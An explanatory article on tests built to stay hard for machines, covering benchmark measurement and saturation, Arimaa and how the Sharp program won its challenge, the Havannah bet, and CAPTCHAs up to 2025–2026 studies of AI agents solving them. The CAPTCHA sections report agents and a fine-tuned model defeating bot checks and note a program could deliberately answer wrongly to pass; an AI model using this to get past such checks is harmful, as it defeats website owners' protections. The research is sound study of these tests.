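# Tests built to stay hard for machines, and how long they lasted

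## What counts as a test built to resist machines, and how to time it

A test built to resist machines is a game, puzzle or exam that its makers intend computers to fail and, usually, people to pass. Designers have produced many since about 2000. The best known include the CAPTCHA, a distorted word that visitors to a website must read before opening an account; Arimaa, a board game played with an ordinary chess set; ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples; and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

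A test belongs in this group if its designer meant it to be hard for machines. Chess doesn't qualify, because nobody invented it for that purpose, even though computers lost to the best human players for decades. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems) don't qualify either, because they are hard for machines only as a result of the job itself being hard. Arimaa does qualify. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, set out to make a game that people would find simple and computers would not, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arimaa's website says that, as far as its makers know, it is the first game designed for that purpose. A designer with this aim is making a prediction about machines, which can be checked against later events.

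The word "usually" is needed because designers differ on how hard a test should be for people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, gives its principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" on its page *ARC-AGI*. Other designers write questions that only specialists can answer, which ARC Prize (2025) describes as testing "PhD++" skills. A machine that fails a puzzle most adults can solve lacks an ordinary human ability, whereas nearly everyone would fail a research problem.

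### Four purposes

Designers build these tests for four purposes, and "beaten" means something different for each.

A CAPTCHA is meant to keep programs out of a website. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined it in *CAPTCHA* as a test that most humans can pass and current programs cannot. A spammer's program can defeat it without matching people, because a program that passes one time in ten can try ten times as often. The website can respond by setting two puzzles in a row, which cuts that program's success rate to one in a hundred. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that repetition can widen any gap between people and programs as far as the designer likes, but in practice visitors' patience limits the number of puzzles. A CAPTCHA has failed once keeping programs out annoys visitors more than the website's owner will accept.

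Syed and Syed published the rules of Arimaa with a challenge to AI researchers and a $10,000 prize. They wanted to provoke research into new approaches that would replace brute-force search, in which a program tries out sequences of moves as far ahead as it can. A program could win the prize with a better-tuned brute-force search, but that would not achieve their purpose.

Other tests measure progress, and they become less useful when they saturate. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the highest attainable mark that their scores no longer distinguish them. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that even a benchmark already saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it puts a number on what had been a vague impression.

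The fourth purpose is to rule out danger. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, and developers use the result when they decide on release and safeguards. Treating a low score as evidence that the model lacks the capability is called a rule-out. Such a test can stop working long before any machine nears full marks, because even a middling score gives no reassurance. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that fixed benchmarks were ceasing to provide upper bounds on what models can do. A low score is not conclusive either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends so heavily on the chosen examples and prompts that it is hard to show that a system cannot do something.

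### What a designer claims

A theory of difficulty is a designer's stated or implied explanation of why machines will fail a task and for how long. It combines a claim about what the task requires with a claim about when machines will have it.

Arimaa's makers explained why the game should be hard for machines and estimated how long it would stay hard. A player has thousands of possible moves each turn, compared with about 30 in chess, so they held that searching ahead would not be enough and that good play required something closer to human judgement. They estimated that a program that only searched ahead would not beat the best human until at least 2020, but added that advances in AI could bring the date forward significantly.

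Either claim can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose a designer writes puzzles about everyday situations, believing that they require common sense and that machines will lack it for twenty years. After two years, a program passes. If it exploited telltale patterns of words, the designer was wrong about what the puzzles require, and machines may still lack common sense. If the program passed because it had acquired common sense, the designer was right about the puzzles but wrong about the timing. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes further evidence, such as the program's results on reworded puzzles.

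The claim about requirements raises a question that psychologists have long called construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The claim about timing has no comparable theory or proof behind it. Von Ahn and colleagues observe that nobody can prove programs are unable to pass a test that people pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. They therefore define an AI problem as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find, so whether a problem counts as hard depends partly on expert opinion at the time. They also concede that many in that community expect every hard problem to be solved eventually.

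### Testing a language model

Many newer tests target language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The tester puts each question into a prompt with instructions on how to answer, chooses settings such as how random the model's word choice is, and collects the reply. A script, or sometimes a second model, compares the reply with the answer key. The score is the share of correct answers, often averaged over several runs. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers, so it uses more computation on each question.

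Longer tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, also need a harness, the software around the model that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts. Many engineers call it a scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, changing only the harness shifted results by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, engineers at Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and found that success rates rose when they allowed more computing resources. A low score may therefore reflect too little elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, rather than a weak model.

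High scores can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. Contamination lets the model recall answers it should have to work out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), which includes near-duplicates in its definition, also cautions that a model trained on 10,000 questions of one type may solve a new one by familiarity. Designers guard against contamination with a held-out set, items they keep secret so that nobody can train on them. Secrecy may not delay saturation much, however. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 public benchmarks with four private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation, although four is a very small sample.

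Some designers also use adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. This guarantees a low starting score, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 20 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and a model correctly answers 85% of the other 980, filtering leaves 147 sound questions. It probably also leaves all 20 bad ones, because the model's correct answers to them are marked wrong. Questions with wrong keys would then make up 12% of the test, up from 2%.

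Errors in the answer key set a test's ceiling, the highest score a perfect test-taker could get. Such errors are common. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found label errors throughout popular benchmarks and revised examples from fifteen of them to remove errors and ambiguity.

The other reference point is the human baseline, the measured score of a described group of people on the same test. The description matters as much as the number. ARC Prize tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of its puzzles. The average person scored 66%, but the pooled answers of five to ten people contain a correct answer to every question, according to an interview in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. A machine scoring 80% would be ahead of the average person and well behind the small group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard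 for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, calls for reports to include the number of participants, their qualifications and how testers recruited them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that claims of superhuman language ability lacked adequate grounds, and recommends training and paying human participants better, to mirror the effort that engineers spend on their systems.

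### One exam, several lifetimes

A test's lifetime is the time from its publication to the date a machine beats it, so measuring it requires a stated criterion for beating the test. An invented exam shows how much the lifetime depends on that criterion. The exam has 200 questions and is published in January 2023. Its answer key is wrong on ten questions, or 5%, so a perfect test-taker scores 95%, which is the ceiling. Forty graduate students average 80%, which is the human baseline. The designers also promise a prize to the first machine that outscores one of their colleagues, who got 70%.

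| Date | Best machine score | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 24% | 3.0 | 18.1–29.9% |
| March 2024 | 72% | 3.2 | 65.8–78.2% |
| November 2024 | 81% | 2.8 | 75.6–86.4% |
| August 2025 | 88% | 2.3 | 83.5–92.5% |
| May 2026 | 94% | 1.7 | 90.7–97.3% |

The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the designers had written 200 other questions of the same kind. For a system that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.81 and n = 200, that gives √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200), or about 0.028 (2.8 percentage points). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that testers publish this figure beside every score. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

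If we stop the clock at the first machine win, in March 2024, the exam lasts 14 months. The winning margin is four questions, 144 correct against the colleague's 140, and could easily be luck. Machines match the human baseline in November 2024, after 22 months, if we take the 81% at face value. If we require the whole interval to be above 80%, the exam lasts until August 2025, or 31 months, and even that ignores the uncertainty in the students' average. The machines come within one standard error of the ceiling in May 2026, after 40 months.

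The last interval extends above the 95% ceiling. An actual score of 97% would be suspicious, because a system can score above 95% only by matching some of the wrong answers in the key. It may make the same mistakes as the question-writers, or it may have seen the key.

Suppose a rival system scores 92% in the same month. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 2.5 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that the rival is better. Since both systems answered the same questions, Miller advises comparing them question by question. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the error drops to about 1.8 points, which is still too large to separate them. Where questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, Miller found errors up to three times as large as the simple formula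 gives. Published rankings often ignore these errors. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

At this point the invented exam is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues consider a test saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum score. They also turn this idea into a numerical index. Systems bunched together at 40% have only stagnated, and a better method may separate them again. A test is not necessarily saturated when machines pass the human baseline, because it can still rank them.

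In a game, the human baseline can move. Juhnke (2014), in *Creating computer-resistant chess variants*, recalls that within months of Arimaa's publication in late 2002, the programmer David Fotland had an engine that played as well as any human. People then found better strategies and pulled ahead again. Arimaa lasted only a few months if the test ends when a program first matches the best human players, but more than a decade if it ends when a program wins the official challenge. The prize was still unclaimed when Juhnke, a two-time Arimaa world champion, was writing. A program by David Wu eventually won the challenge by defeating three human opponents, according to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile David Wu, A.B. ’11*.

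### The tests that nobody remembers

People remember the tests that machines beat with some publicity, but they forget two other groups. Leaving those groups out distorts any estimate of how long such tests last.

Some tests have never been seriously attacked. Juhnke observed that a chess variant generally passes for computer-resistant only until it attracts enough attention for someone to write a dominant program. Donald Green designed the game Octi to thwart computers with a large number of possible moves. In 2014 people could still beat the top programs, but Juhnke doubted whether they would have kept that lead against serious development. Neglect is also common among ordinary benchmarks. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing,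 and only 51% had results from three or more dates. They note that flat scores may mean that researchers lost interest. Counting a neglected test as a survivor overstates its designers' success.

Tests that machines haven't yet beaten, by contrast, raise the average lifetime. Suppose five tests appear on the same day. Three are beaten after two years, and the other two have survived five years of determined attempts to beat them. The average lifetime of the beaten tests is two years, but the average for all five is at least 3.2 years, and the exact figure won't be known until the last two are beaten. Statisticians call such unfinished lifetimes censored, and they usually record each as "at least five years" instead of dropping it. This works only if people have kept trying to beat the test, because five years without a win on a neglected test mostly reflects a lack of interest in beating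 it.

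## Arimaa, a board game designed against search

Omar Syed's first attempt at a game that computers would play badly was essentially chess with four moves a turn. That multiplied the possible moves, but it also let the whole board change between turns, and computers cope with sudden changes better than people do. Juhnke recounts that Syed soon concluded four-move chess would increase the computers' advantage, and he dropped it. In Arimaa, which he published in 2002, a player still makes up to four moves a turn, but each one takes a piece only one square. Syed also wanted rules that his four-year-old son could understand.

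Each player has, from strongest to weakest, an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. Players begin by arranging their pieces however they like on the two rows nearest to them. On each turn a player takes up to four steps, with one piece or several. A step moves a piece one square forward, backward or sideways, except that rabbits can't go backward. A piece can push or pull a weaker enemy piece beside it, which takes two steps. It also freezes any weaker enemy piece beside it, unless a piece from that enemy's own side is next to the weaker piece. Four squares are traps, and a piece on a trap leaves the game if no friendly piece is beside it. The usual way to win is to get a rabbit to the far side of the board.

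### Why Syed expected programs to fail

Syed's main argument was based on the branching factor, the number of moves available at each turn. David Wu, who eventually won the Challenge, puts it at about 17,000 for Arimaa in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*.

On Arimaa's website, Syed estimated how long a computer would take to search two turns ahead for each player, assuming 20,000 possible moves a turn. It would have to examine 20,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷, positions. At a billion positions a second, which he took to be five times faster than Deep Blue, the search would take 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years. The same search in chess, with 30 moves a turn, covers 810,000 positions and takes less than a thousandth of a second.

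Syed also tried to remove two aids that chess programs had. One was the opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves. Because players set up their own pieces, each side has 64,864,800 possible arrangements, too many to prepare for. The other was the endgame table, a database of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. Arimaa games often end with most of the pieces still on the board, so a program would rarely use one.

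Syed's last reason was that Arimaa rewards position more than tactics. Captures are harder to force than in chess, because an elephant beside a trap protects every friendly piece there, and no piece is strong enough to push the elephant away. Players have to build small advantages over many turns. He thought computers were very good at spotting tactics but much worse at judging which side had the better position when neither had captured any pieces.

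Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa* (2011), compares the game's size with that of chess. Arimaa has fewer possible positions, roughly 10⁴³ against 10⁴⁷, but its tree of possible games is much larger, with about 10⁴⁰² positions against 10¹²³ for chess.

A large game tree makes play harder for people as well as computers. Computers kept their lead over people in Seirawan Chess, which adds two powerful pieces to ordinary chess, although its co-inventor, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, had expected the extra complexity to trouble them. In a later paper, Wu argues that Arimaa favoured people because its board changes slowly for a game with so many possible moves, so players can plan ahead and remember how a local fight stands.

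### Eleven human wins, then a loss

Syed announced the prize in November 2002, according to a press release from Emediawire. Under the terms on Arimaa's Challenge page, a program had to defeat three selected human players, in at least three games each, before 2020. It had to run on an off-the-shelf computer, so nobody could win by building a special machine as IBM had done. Each year, the winner of a tournament between programs earned the right to attempt the challenge.

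The first challenger, in 2004, was Bomb, by the game programmer David Fotland. Syed played all eight games himself and won them all. Fotland (2006) writes in *Building a World-Champion Arimaa Program* that none of the eight was easy.

| Year | Challenge result | Sharp's rating at two minutes a move |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Humans 8–0 | |
| 2005 | Humans 7–1 | |
| 2006 | Humans 8–1 | |
| 2007 | Humans 8–1 | |
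| 2008 | Humans 9–0 | 1513 |
| 2009 | Humans 7–2 | |
| 2010 | Humans 6–3 | 2035 |
| 2011 | Humans 8–1 | 1980 |
| 2012 | Humans 6–3 | 2117 |
| 2013 | Humans 8–1 | |
| 2014 | Humans 7–2 | 2172 |
| 2015 | Computer 7–2 | 2487 |

The right-hand column covers Wu's program, Sharp, which was not the challenger every year. The ratings use the Elo system, in which a 200-point lead means odds of winning of about 3 to 1 and a 400-point lead means about 10 to 1.

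Humans won 82 of the 97 games up to 2014, and their last two match victories were as lopsided as those of 2006 and 2009, so the scores gave little warning that a program would soon win. Wu, who knew the programs well, predicted in the 2011 thesis that they would catch up in "one or two decades". Sharp won the Challenge four years later, on 18 April 2015, about twelve and a half years after Syed announced the prize.

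Nine games is a small sample. In a match of that length between equally strong sides, a given side will win at least seven games about 9% of the time. Wu thought that luck probably played some part, but other results also supported Sharp's strength, including a 28–2 record against human players in the screening matches. Even so, Wu judged that the program did not yet unambiguously dominate the best human players. Syed had originally offered the prize for a program "considerably better" than the top humans. Sharp met the official terms of the Challenge in 2015, but it is doubtful that it met that earlier standard then.

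### How a chess-style program won

Sharp used alpha-beta search, the core method of most strong chess programs of the time. The program looks ahead to a limited depth, assuming that each side will pick its best move, and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead. It saves work by abandoning a move once it has proved that the move is worse than another.

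Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees a score of at least 3, and the first reply it tries against move B limits B to a score of 1. It can drop B without examining any other reply. If it had tried the opponent's weaker replies first, it might have examined thousands before finding one that rules out B. The order in which a program examines moves therefore determines how much it can skip.

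With perfect move ordering, Syed's imaginary computer would need 0.8 seconds instead of five years. To find the value of a position, the program has to prove that it can guarantee a certain score and that the opponent can stop it from getting more. For the first proof, it considers one move at each of its own turns and all 20,000 replies at each of the opponent's. Over four turns, that makes 20,000 × 20,000, or 4 × 10⁸, final positions. The second proof needs the same number with the roles reversed, for a total of about 8 × 10⁸. In general, according to Wu's thesis, perfect ordering reduces the work from the order of bᵈ to the order of b^(d/2), where b is the branching factor and d is the number of turns.

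This bound is idealised, and Sharp did not achieve it. It assumes that the program always tries the best move first, and a program that could do that would hardly need to search. Real programs were also far slower than Syed's imaginary one. Bomb examined at most 250,000 positions a second on a 2004 desktop computer, and at that speed even 8 × 10⁸ positions would take nearly an hour. Syed knew that programs could skip moves in this way, which is called pruning, but said that too many positions would remain for a deep search. This was true of programs for the next several years. In 2011 the best ones, given a minute or two per turn, could not completely search typical positions beyond three turns.

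Wu's main achievement was better ordering. He treated each move as a bundle of features, such as capturing a horse or moving a horse to a particular square, and gave every feature a strength. A move's strength is the product of the strengths of its features. The estimated chance that an expert would choose the move is its strength divided by the total for all legal moves:

P(move j) = γⱼ / (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ)

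If capturing a horse has a strength of 6 and defending a trap has a strength of 2, a move that does both has a strength of 12, the two multiplied together. If the only other legal moves have strengths of 3 and 1, the model gives that move a 12 in 16 chance, or 75%, of being played. This is a Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians normally use to predict the winners of contests. Wu fitted the strengths to the moves in several thousand games between strong players.

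He then tested the ranking on about 21,000 positions from games he had not used to build it. It put the expert's move first in only 15% of positions, but in the top 1% in 81% of them and in the top 10% in 97.5%. With an average of 16,567 legal moves, the top 1% is about 166 moves. So although the model was poor at picking the best move, it was very good at identifying thousands that were probably not worth much time.

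Sharp still searched the low-ranked moves, but less deeply. It reduced the search depth by one step for moves below the top 10% and by two steps for those below roughly the top 20%. If such a move turned out better than expected, the program searched it again at full depth.

Ranking every legal move took about a tenth of a second. That was fast enough for the position on the board but much too slow for the huge number of positions deeper in the search. For those, Wu wrote routines, which he called tactical move generators, that produced promising moves directly. Some generated moves that pushed an enemy piece beside a trap or rescued a piece under threat. He compared their output with expert games to find important moves they had missed, then added more routines.

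By 2015 the generators produced only about 3% of the legal moves, but the best of these recovered about 97% of the expert move's advantage over passing, by Sharp's own evaluation. The program could then search the other moves up to four steps less deeply. The generators added 80 rating points in games against older versions, more than any other single change to the search in several years.

Wu built the evaluation function largely by hand, with thousands of lines of code and hundreds of numerical settings. Wu would find a position that Sharp had misjudged, change the formula, and test the new version in hundreds or thousands of games against older ones. One addition encouraged pieces to stand near the enemy pieces they could most efficiently beat, such as a camel near the opposing horses. Human players had long known this principle, and adding it was worth almost another 80 points.

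A smaller addition countered a trick people had used to win games they were losing. They would sacrifice several pieces to start a rush for the far row, and the program would take the pieces and lose. Wu changed the formula to estimate the chance that such a rush would decide the game, whatever the balance of pieces elsewhere.

### Where Syed's reasoning went wrong

Syed was right about the number of moves but inferred too much from it, because a program could safely give most of them very little attention. According to Wu's thesis, top human players could already play consistently well while considering as few as two or three moves a turn. They recognised good moves by local patterns, and a fairly simple statistical model could learn enough of those patterns to rank moves for a program.

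Stored openings and endings mattered less than Syed supposed. Juhnke points out that Chess960, a form of chess that takes away the opening book, hardly changed the balance between people and computers. Programs also did not need tables to play Arimaa endings well. Once many pieces had gone, both sides threatened to reach the far row, and exact calculation counted for more. By 2011 programs often outplayed the best humans at that stage.

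The claim about position proved more accurate. Sharp needed years of hand-tuning to evaluate quiet positions tolerably, and in 2015 Wu still considered its evaluation of openings particularly weak.

The 2020 forecast is harder to judge, because Syed made an exception for advances in AI. Sharp's ranking of moves came from human games, so it arguably fell under the exception. But chess programs had also combined search with human knowledge, and Sharp was much closer to them than to the "radically different" methods Syed hoped the prize would encourage. If winning the Challenge is the criterion, the forecast looks about five years too long.

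Rin and Schipper (2024) showed in *Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard* that Arimaa on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This result concerns perfect play as the board grows. It would not have ruled out a program beating people on the ordinary board, because the program only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent.

A new game has a weak human baseline at first, and in Arimaa's first years its human players were beginners. Fotland agreed that Arimaa was harder for computers than chess, but he expected to win the prize anyway, because the game was new and "people are not very good at it yet". His program, Bomb, took an early lead after about three months' work. Once people stopped giving pieces away, he could not regain that lead, although he worked on the program from September 2003 to the end of the year.

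Programmers' effort was uneven too. Fotland gave up work on Arimaa after 2005, yet Bomb kept winning the yearly tournament between programs until 2008. Arimaa probably stayed hard for machines as long as it did partly because few people were working seriously on it. But neglect can't be the whole explanation, since Juhnke names four programmers with world computer championships in other games who tried Arimaa, and none of them produced a program that could beat the best humans.

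### The Havannah bet

Christian Freeling, a Dutch game designer, made a similar prediction in 2002 about Havannah, which he had invented in 1979. Players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board, and the stones never move or leave it. A player wins by forming a closed ring, a chain between two corners or a chain joining three sides. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Freeling bet €1,000 in an open letter to the magazine *Abstract Games* that within ten years no program would win even one game in a ten-game match against him. The match would be played on a board with ten cells on each side.

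Freeling played the match in October 2012 against three programs, Castro, Lajkonik and Wanderer. He won 7–3, according to MindSports, a website about his games, but still lost the bet.

These terms were much harsher on the human than Syed's. A program with a 10% chance of winning each game has a 65% chance of winning at least one game in ten. Freeling had bet that he was almost unbeatable, and he was still clearly the stronger player after the result.

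His reasons for confidence had some merit. Havannah has no captures and no pieces of different value, so a program has little to count when judging who is ahead. Ewalds, Castro's author, agrees in the thesis *Playing and Solving Havannah* (2012) that nobody knew a strong formula for evaluating a position and that the classical methods were therefore ineffective. *Ten Years of Programming MCTS in a Number of Different Games* describes the best programs of the older type as extremely weak, especially on large boards.

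All three programs in the match used a different method, Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each move leads to a win. It spends more of its later games on the moves that have done best. Because each game ends in an actual result, the program can do without a formula for judging unfinished positions. Researchers had developed the method for Go after Freeling made his bet.

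Two researchers had independently tried Monte Carlo search in Arimaa, and Wu's thesis explains why their programs played poorly. In random games an extra rabbit was worth more than the elephant, because it raised the chance that some rabbit would cross the board. Random steps also moved pieces away from the traps they were guarding and quickly ruined a sound position. Random games were more informative in Havannah, probably in part because stones there stay where they are placed.

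Freeling was right that the programs of 2002 could not play his game well, but he did not anticipate a new kind of program. Syed had asked for a new kind of program, but an improved version of the existing kind won his challenge.

Humans stayed ahead of machines at Havannah for some years after the bet. But by January 2020, Cazenave, Chen and colleagues (2020) had reported in *Polygames* that a program trained by playing against itself had beaten strong human players. Neither game is now a special challenge for machines. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) includes both in a set of 22 games for comparing search methods.

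## CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn and colleagues used the poll to explain why a website might need to know whether a visitor is human. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A program judges the answers, rather than a person as in Alan Turing's original test.

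### Security from an unsolved problem

Websites were already using distorted words when von Ahn and colleagues published their theory in 2003. They added an argument borrowed from cryptography. The designer of a cipher usually can't prove that nobody will break it, but can show that breaking it would mean solving a problem that mathematicians haven't been able to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted the same kind of assurance for CAPTCHAs, based on an unsolved AI problem instead of factoring.

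"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a set of questions, the probability of each question coming up, and the correct answers. Some fraction of people must be able to answer the questions. A program solves the problem to a given standard if it answers a stated share of questions correctly within a stated time. A problem is hard only relative to such a standard, and the definition of hardness depends partly on agreement among AI researchers.

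A CAPTCHA has to meet two conditions. First, a stated share of people must pass it with more than a stated probability, which can be established only by measurement. Second, any program that passes more often than a stated limit must be usable to solve the hard AI problem. Cryptographers call this second condition a reduction.

For a distorted word, the reduction is immediate because passing the test and reading words distorted in that way are the same task. The reduction takes more work for MATCHA, another design by von Ahn and colleagues, in which the visitor judges whether one image is a distorted copy of another. They proved that a program with success rate η on a collection of N images would let its owner identify the original of a distorted image at least η/(1 + 2N(1 − η)) of the time. With 1,000 images and 99% success, the guaranteed rate is 4.7%, which is well above the 0.1% expected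 from guessing but far from solving the problem.

Von Ahn and colleagues also required designers to publish the test's code and hide only its random choices. Suppose a test presents paragraphs, some from a secret book and some generated by a program, and the visitor must judge which make sense. It might separate people from programs very well, but anyone who had the book could write a program to pass it without any advance in AI, so it did not count as a CAPTCHA.

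These conditions support what they called a win-win situation. While a CAPTCHA holds, websites can tell people from programs. Once it breaks, somebody has solved an AI problem, which is also a gain if the designer chose a useful one. For example, they suggested that a program able to recognise distorted images or songs could help copyright owners find altered copies.

They did not expect CAPTCHAs to last. They wrote that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that had been precisely stated and publicised, such as chess, and building a CAPTCHA requires the designer to state a problem precisely. They did not predict when CAPTCHAs would be solved, whereas Syed's forecast for Arimaa included a date.

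When the paper appeared, programs had already undermined two of von Ahn and colleagues' own ideas for tests. A program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time. Programs had also overtaken people on a set of visual logic puzzles by Mikhail Bongard, which von Ahn and colleagues had used in a test they proposed in 2000.

### Gap amplification and its cost

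Requiring visitors to pass two puzzles holds back a weak program, but a website can't keep adding puzzles and require visitors to pass them all, because people make mistakes too. If people pass each puzzle 90% of the time, fewer than half will pass seven in a row. The designer instead chooses how many puzzles to give and sets a pass mark between the scores expected from people and from programs. Von Ahn and colleagues call this gap amplification.

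Let β be the success rate of people in one round, η that of the best program, and ε the error rate that the designer will accept, both for turning people away and for letting programs in. The number of rounds needed is then roughly

ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

The gap between people and programs is squared because the typical error in a visitor's average score shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the gap therefore makes the test four times as long.

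The table assumes that people pass 90% of rounds, that each round takes ten seconds, and that the designer accepts 1% errors.

| Program's success (η) | Gap (β − η) | Rounds | Time per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 7 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 0.40 | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 0.10 | 461 | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 85% | 0.05 | 1,842 | 5 hours |
| 89% | 0.01 | 46,052 | 5 days |

The formula gives only the order of magnitude, and the best choice of pass mark would roughly halve the larger figures. Even so, repetition is practical only while programs do much worse than people. When η equals β, no number of rounds can distinguish programs from people, and when η exceeds β, every extra round helps the program.

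### Words, pictures and behaviour

Distorted text lasted about two years after von Ahn and colleagues introduced the idea in 2000, if the criterion is the 80% that Mori and Malik reached on one website's test. If the criterion is near-perfect accuracy, it lasted up to 14 years. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy by 2014.

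Websites moved to image grids, in which the visitor picks the squares that contain some object, and then to checks on how the visitor behaves. In one version of Google's reCAPTCHA, the visitor ticks a box while the service analyses their behaviour. The service may then show an image puzzle. Slider puzzles check the timing of the visitor's drag as well as where the piece ends up.

Searles and colleagues looked at 200 popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. They then paid 1,400 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each, and compared their results with those reported for programs in earlier papers.

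| Type | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA, images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| reCAPTCHA, tick box | 3–5 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

Searles and colleagues slightly overstated their results when they concluded that programs could beat people on both speed and accuracy across these types. The people and the programs did not face the same puzzles, and on reCAPTCHA's images the program was no faster than many of the people. The figure for people's accuracy on distorted text measures how often participants agreed with one another, and it rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. The tick-box figure matches the share of participants whom Google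 did not send on to an image puzzle, so it probably reflects how often Google suspected participants of being programs more than how often they made mistakes.

Still, people had clearly lost any large advantage by 2023, and without one, gap amplification can backfire. If the reCAPTCHA image figures of 81% for people and 85% for the program are accurate, a website that set 100 puzzles and required 84 correct answers would admit the program about two-thirds of the time and a person about a quarter of the time. Admitting only low scorers wouldn't work either, because a program can give wrong answers on purpose.

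In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. Participants who had to solve CAPTCHAs while filling in forms to create accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up only to solve CAPTCHAs.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly target agents. These are language models that can also take in images, running in a harness that gives them screenshots of a web page and carries out their clicks and drags.

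*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as adding up dice, clicking icons in a given order and sliding a piece into a gap. It leaves out distorted text and plain image recognition because simple programs could already solve them. People scored 93.3%, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, scored 40%. Each agent was tested on only one puzzle of each type, so 40% is eight puzzles out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 60%.

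Some of these types did not stay hard for long. In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved the animal-picking puzzle every time. They also solved 80–90% of the "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line.

Part of the original gap also came from tests that didn't bring out everything the models could do. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) ran older models with a different harness, and their scores on Open CaptchaWorld rose by 21 to 26 points, with the best reaching 46.8%. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger set of puzzles of the same 20 types and used part of it to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Training raised the model's score on 4,000 test puzzles from 11.4% to 71.7%. On those puzzles, three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, and two people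 scored 94.1%. Before training, the small model submitted an answer to only about a fifth of the puzzles, but it averaged 56.6% on the four types where the page submits automatically.

Because the older puzzles no longer kept programs out, Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types, with features such as shadows, mirrors, moving shapes and counts that the solver must remember from one screen to the next. They used adversarial filtering, keeping a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial batch and people solved more than 90%. On the finished test, people scored 98.8% and took about 31 seconds per puzzle. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 5.9%, and its run cost more than $3,000. The filter guaranteed a low score only for models that fail in the same way as Gemini 3 Flash, but models from four other companies also scored below 6%.

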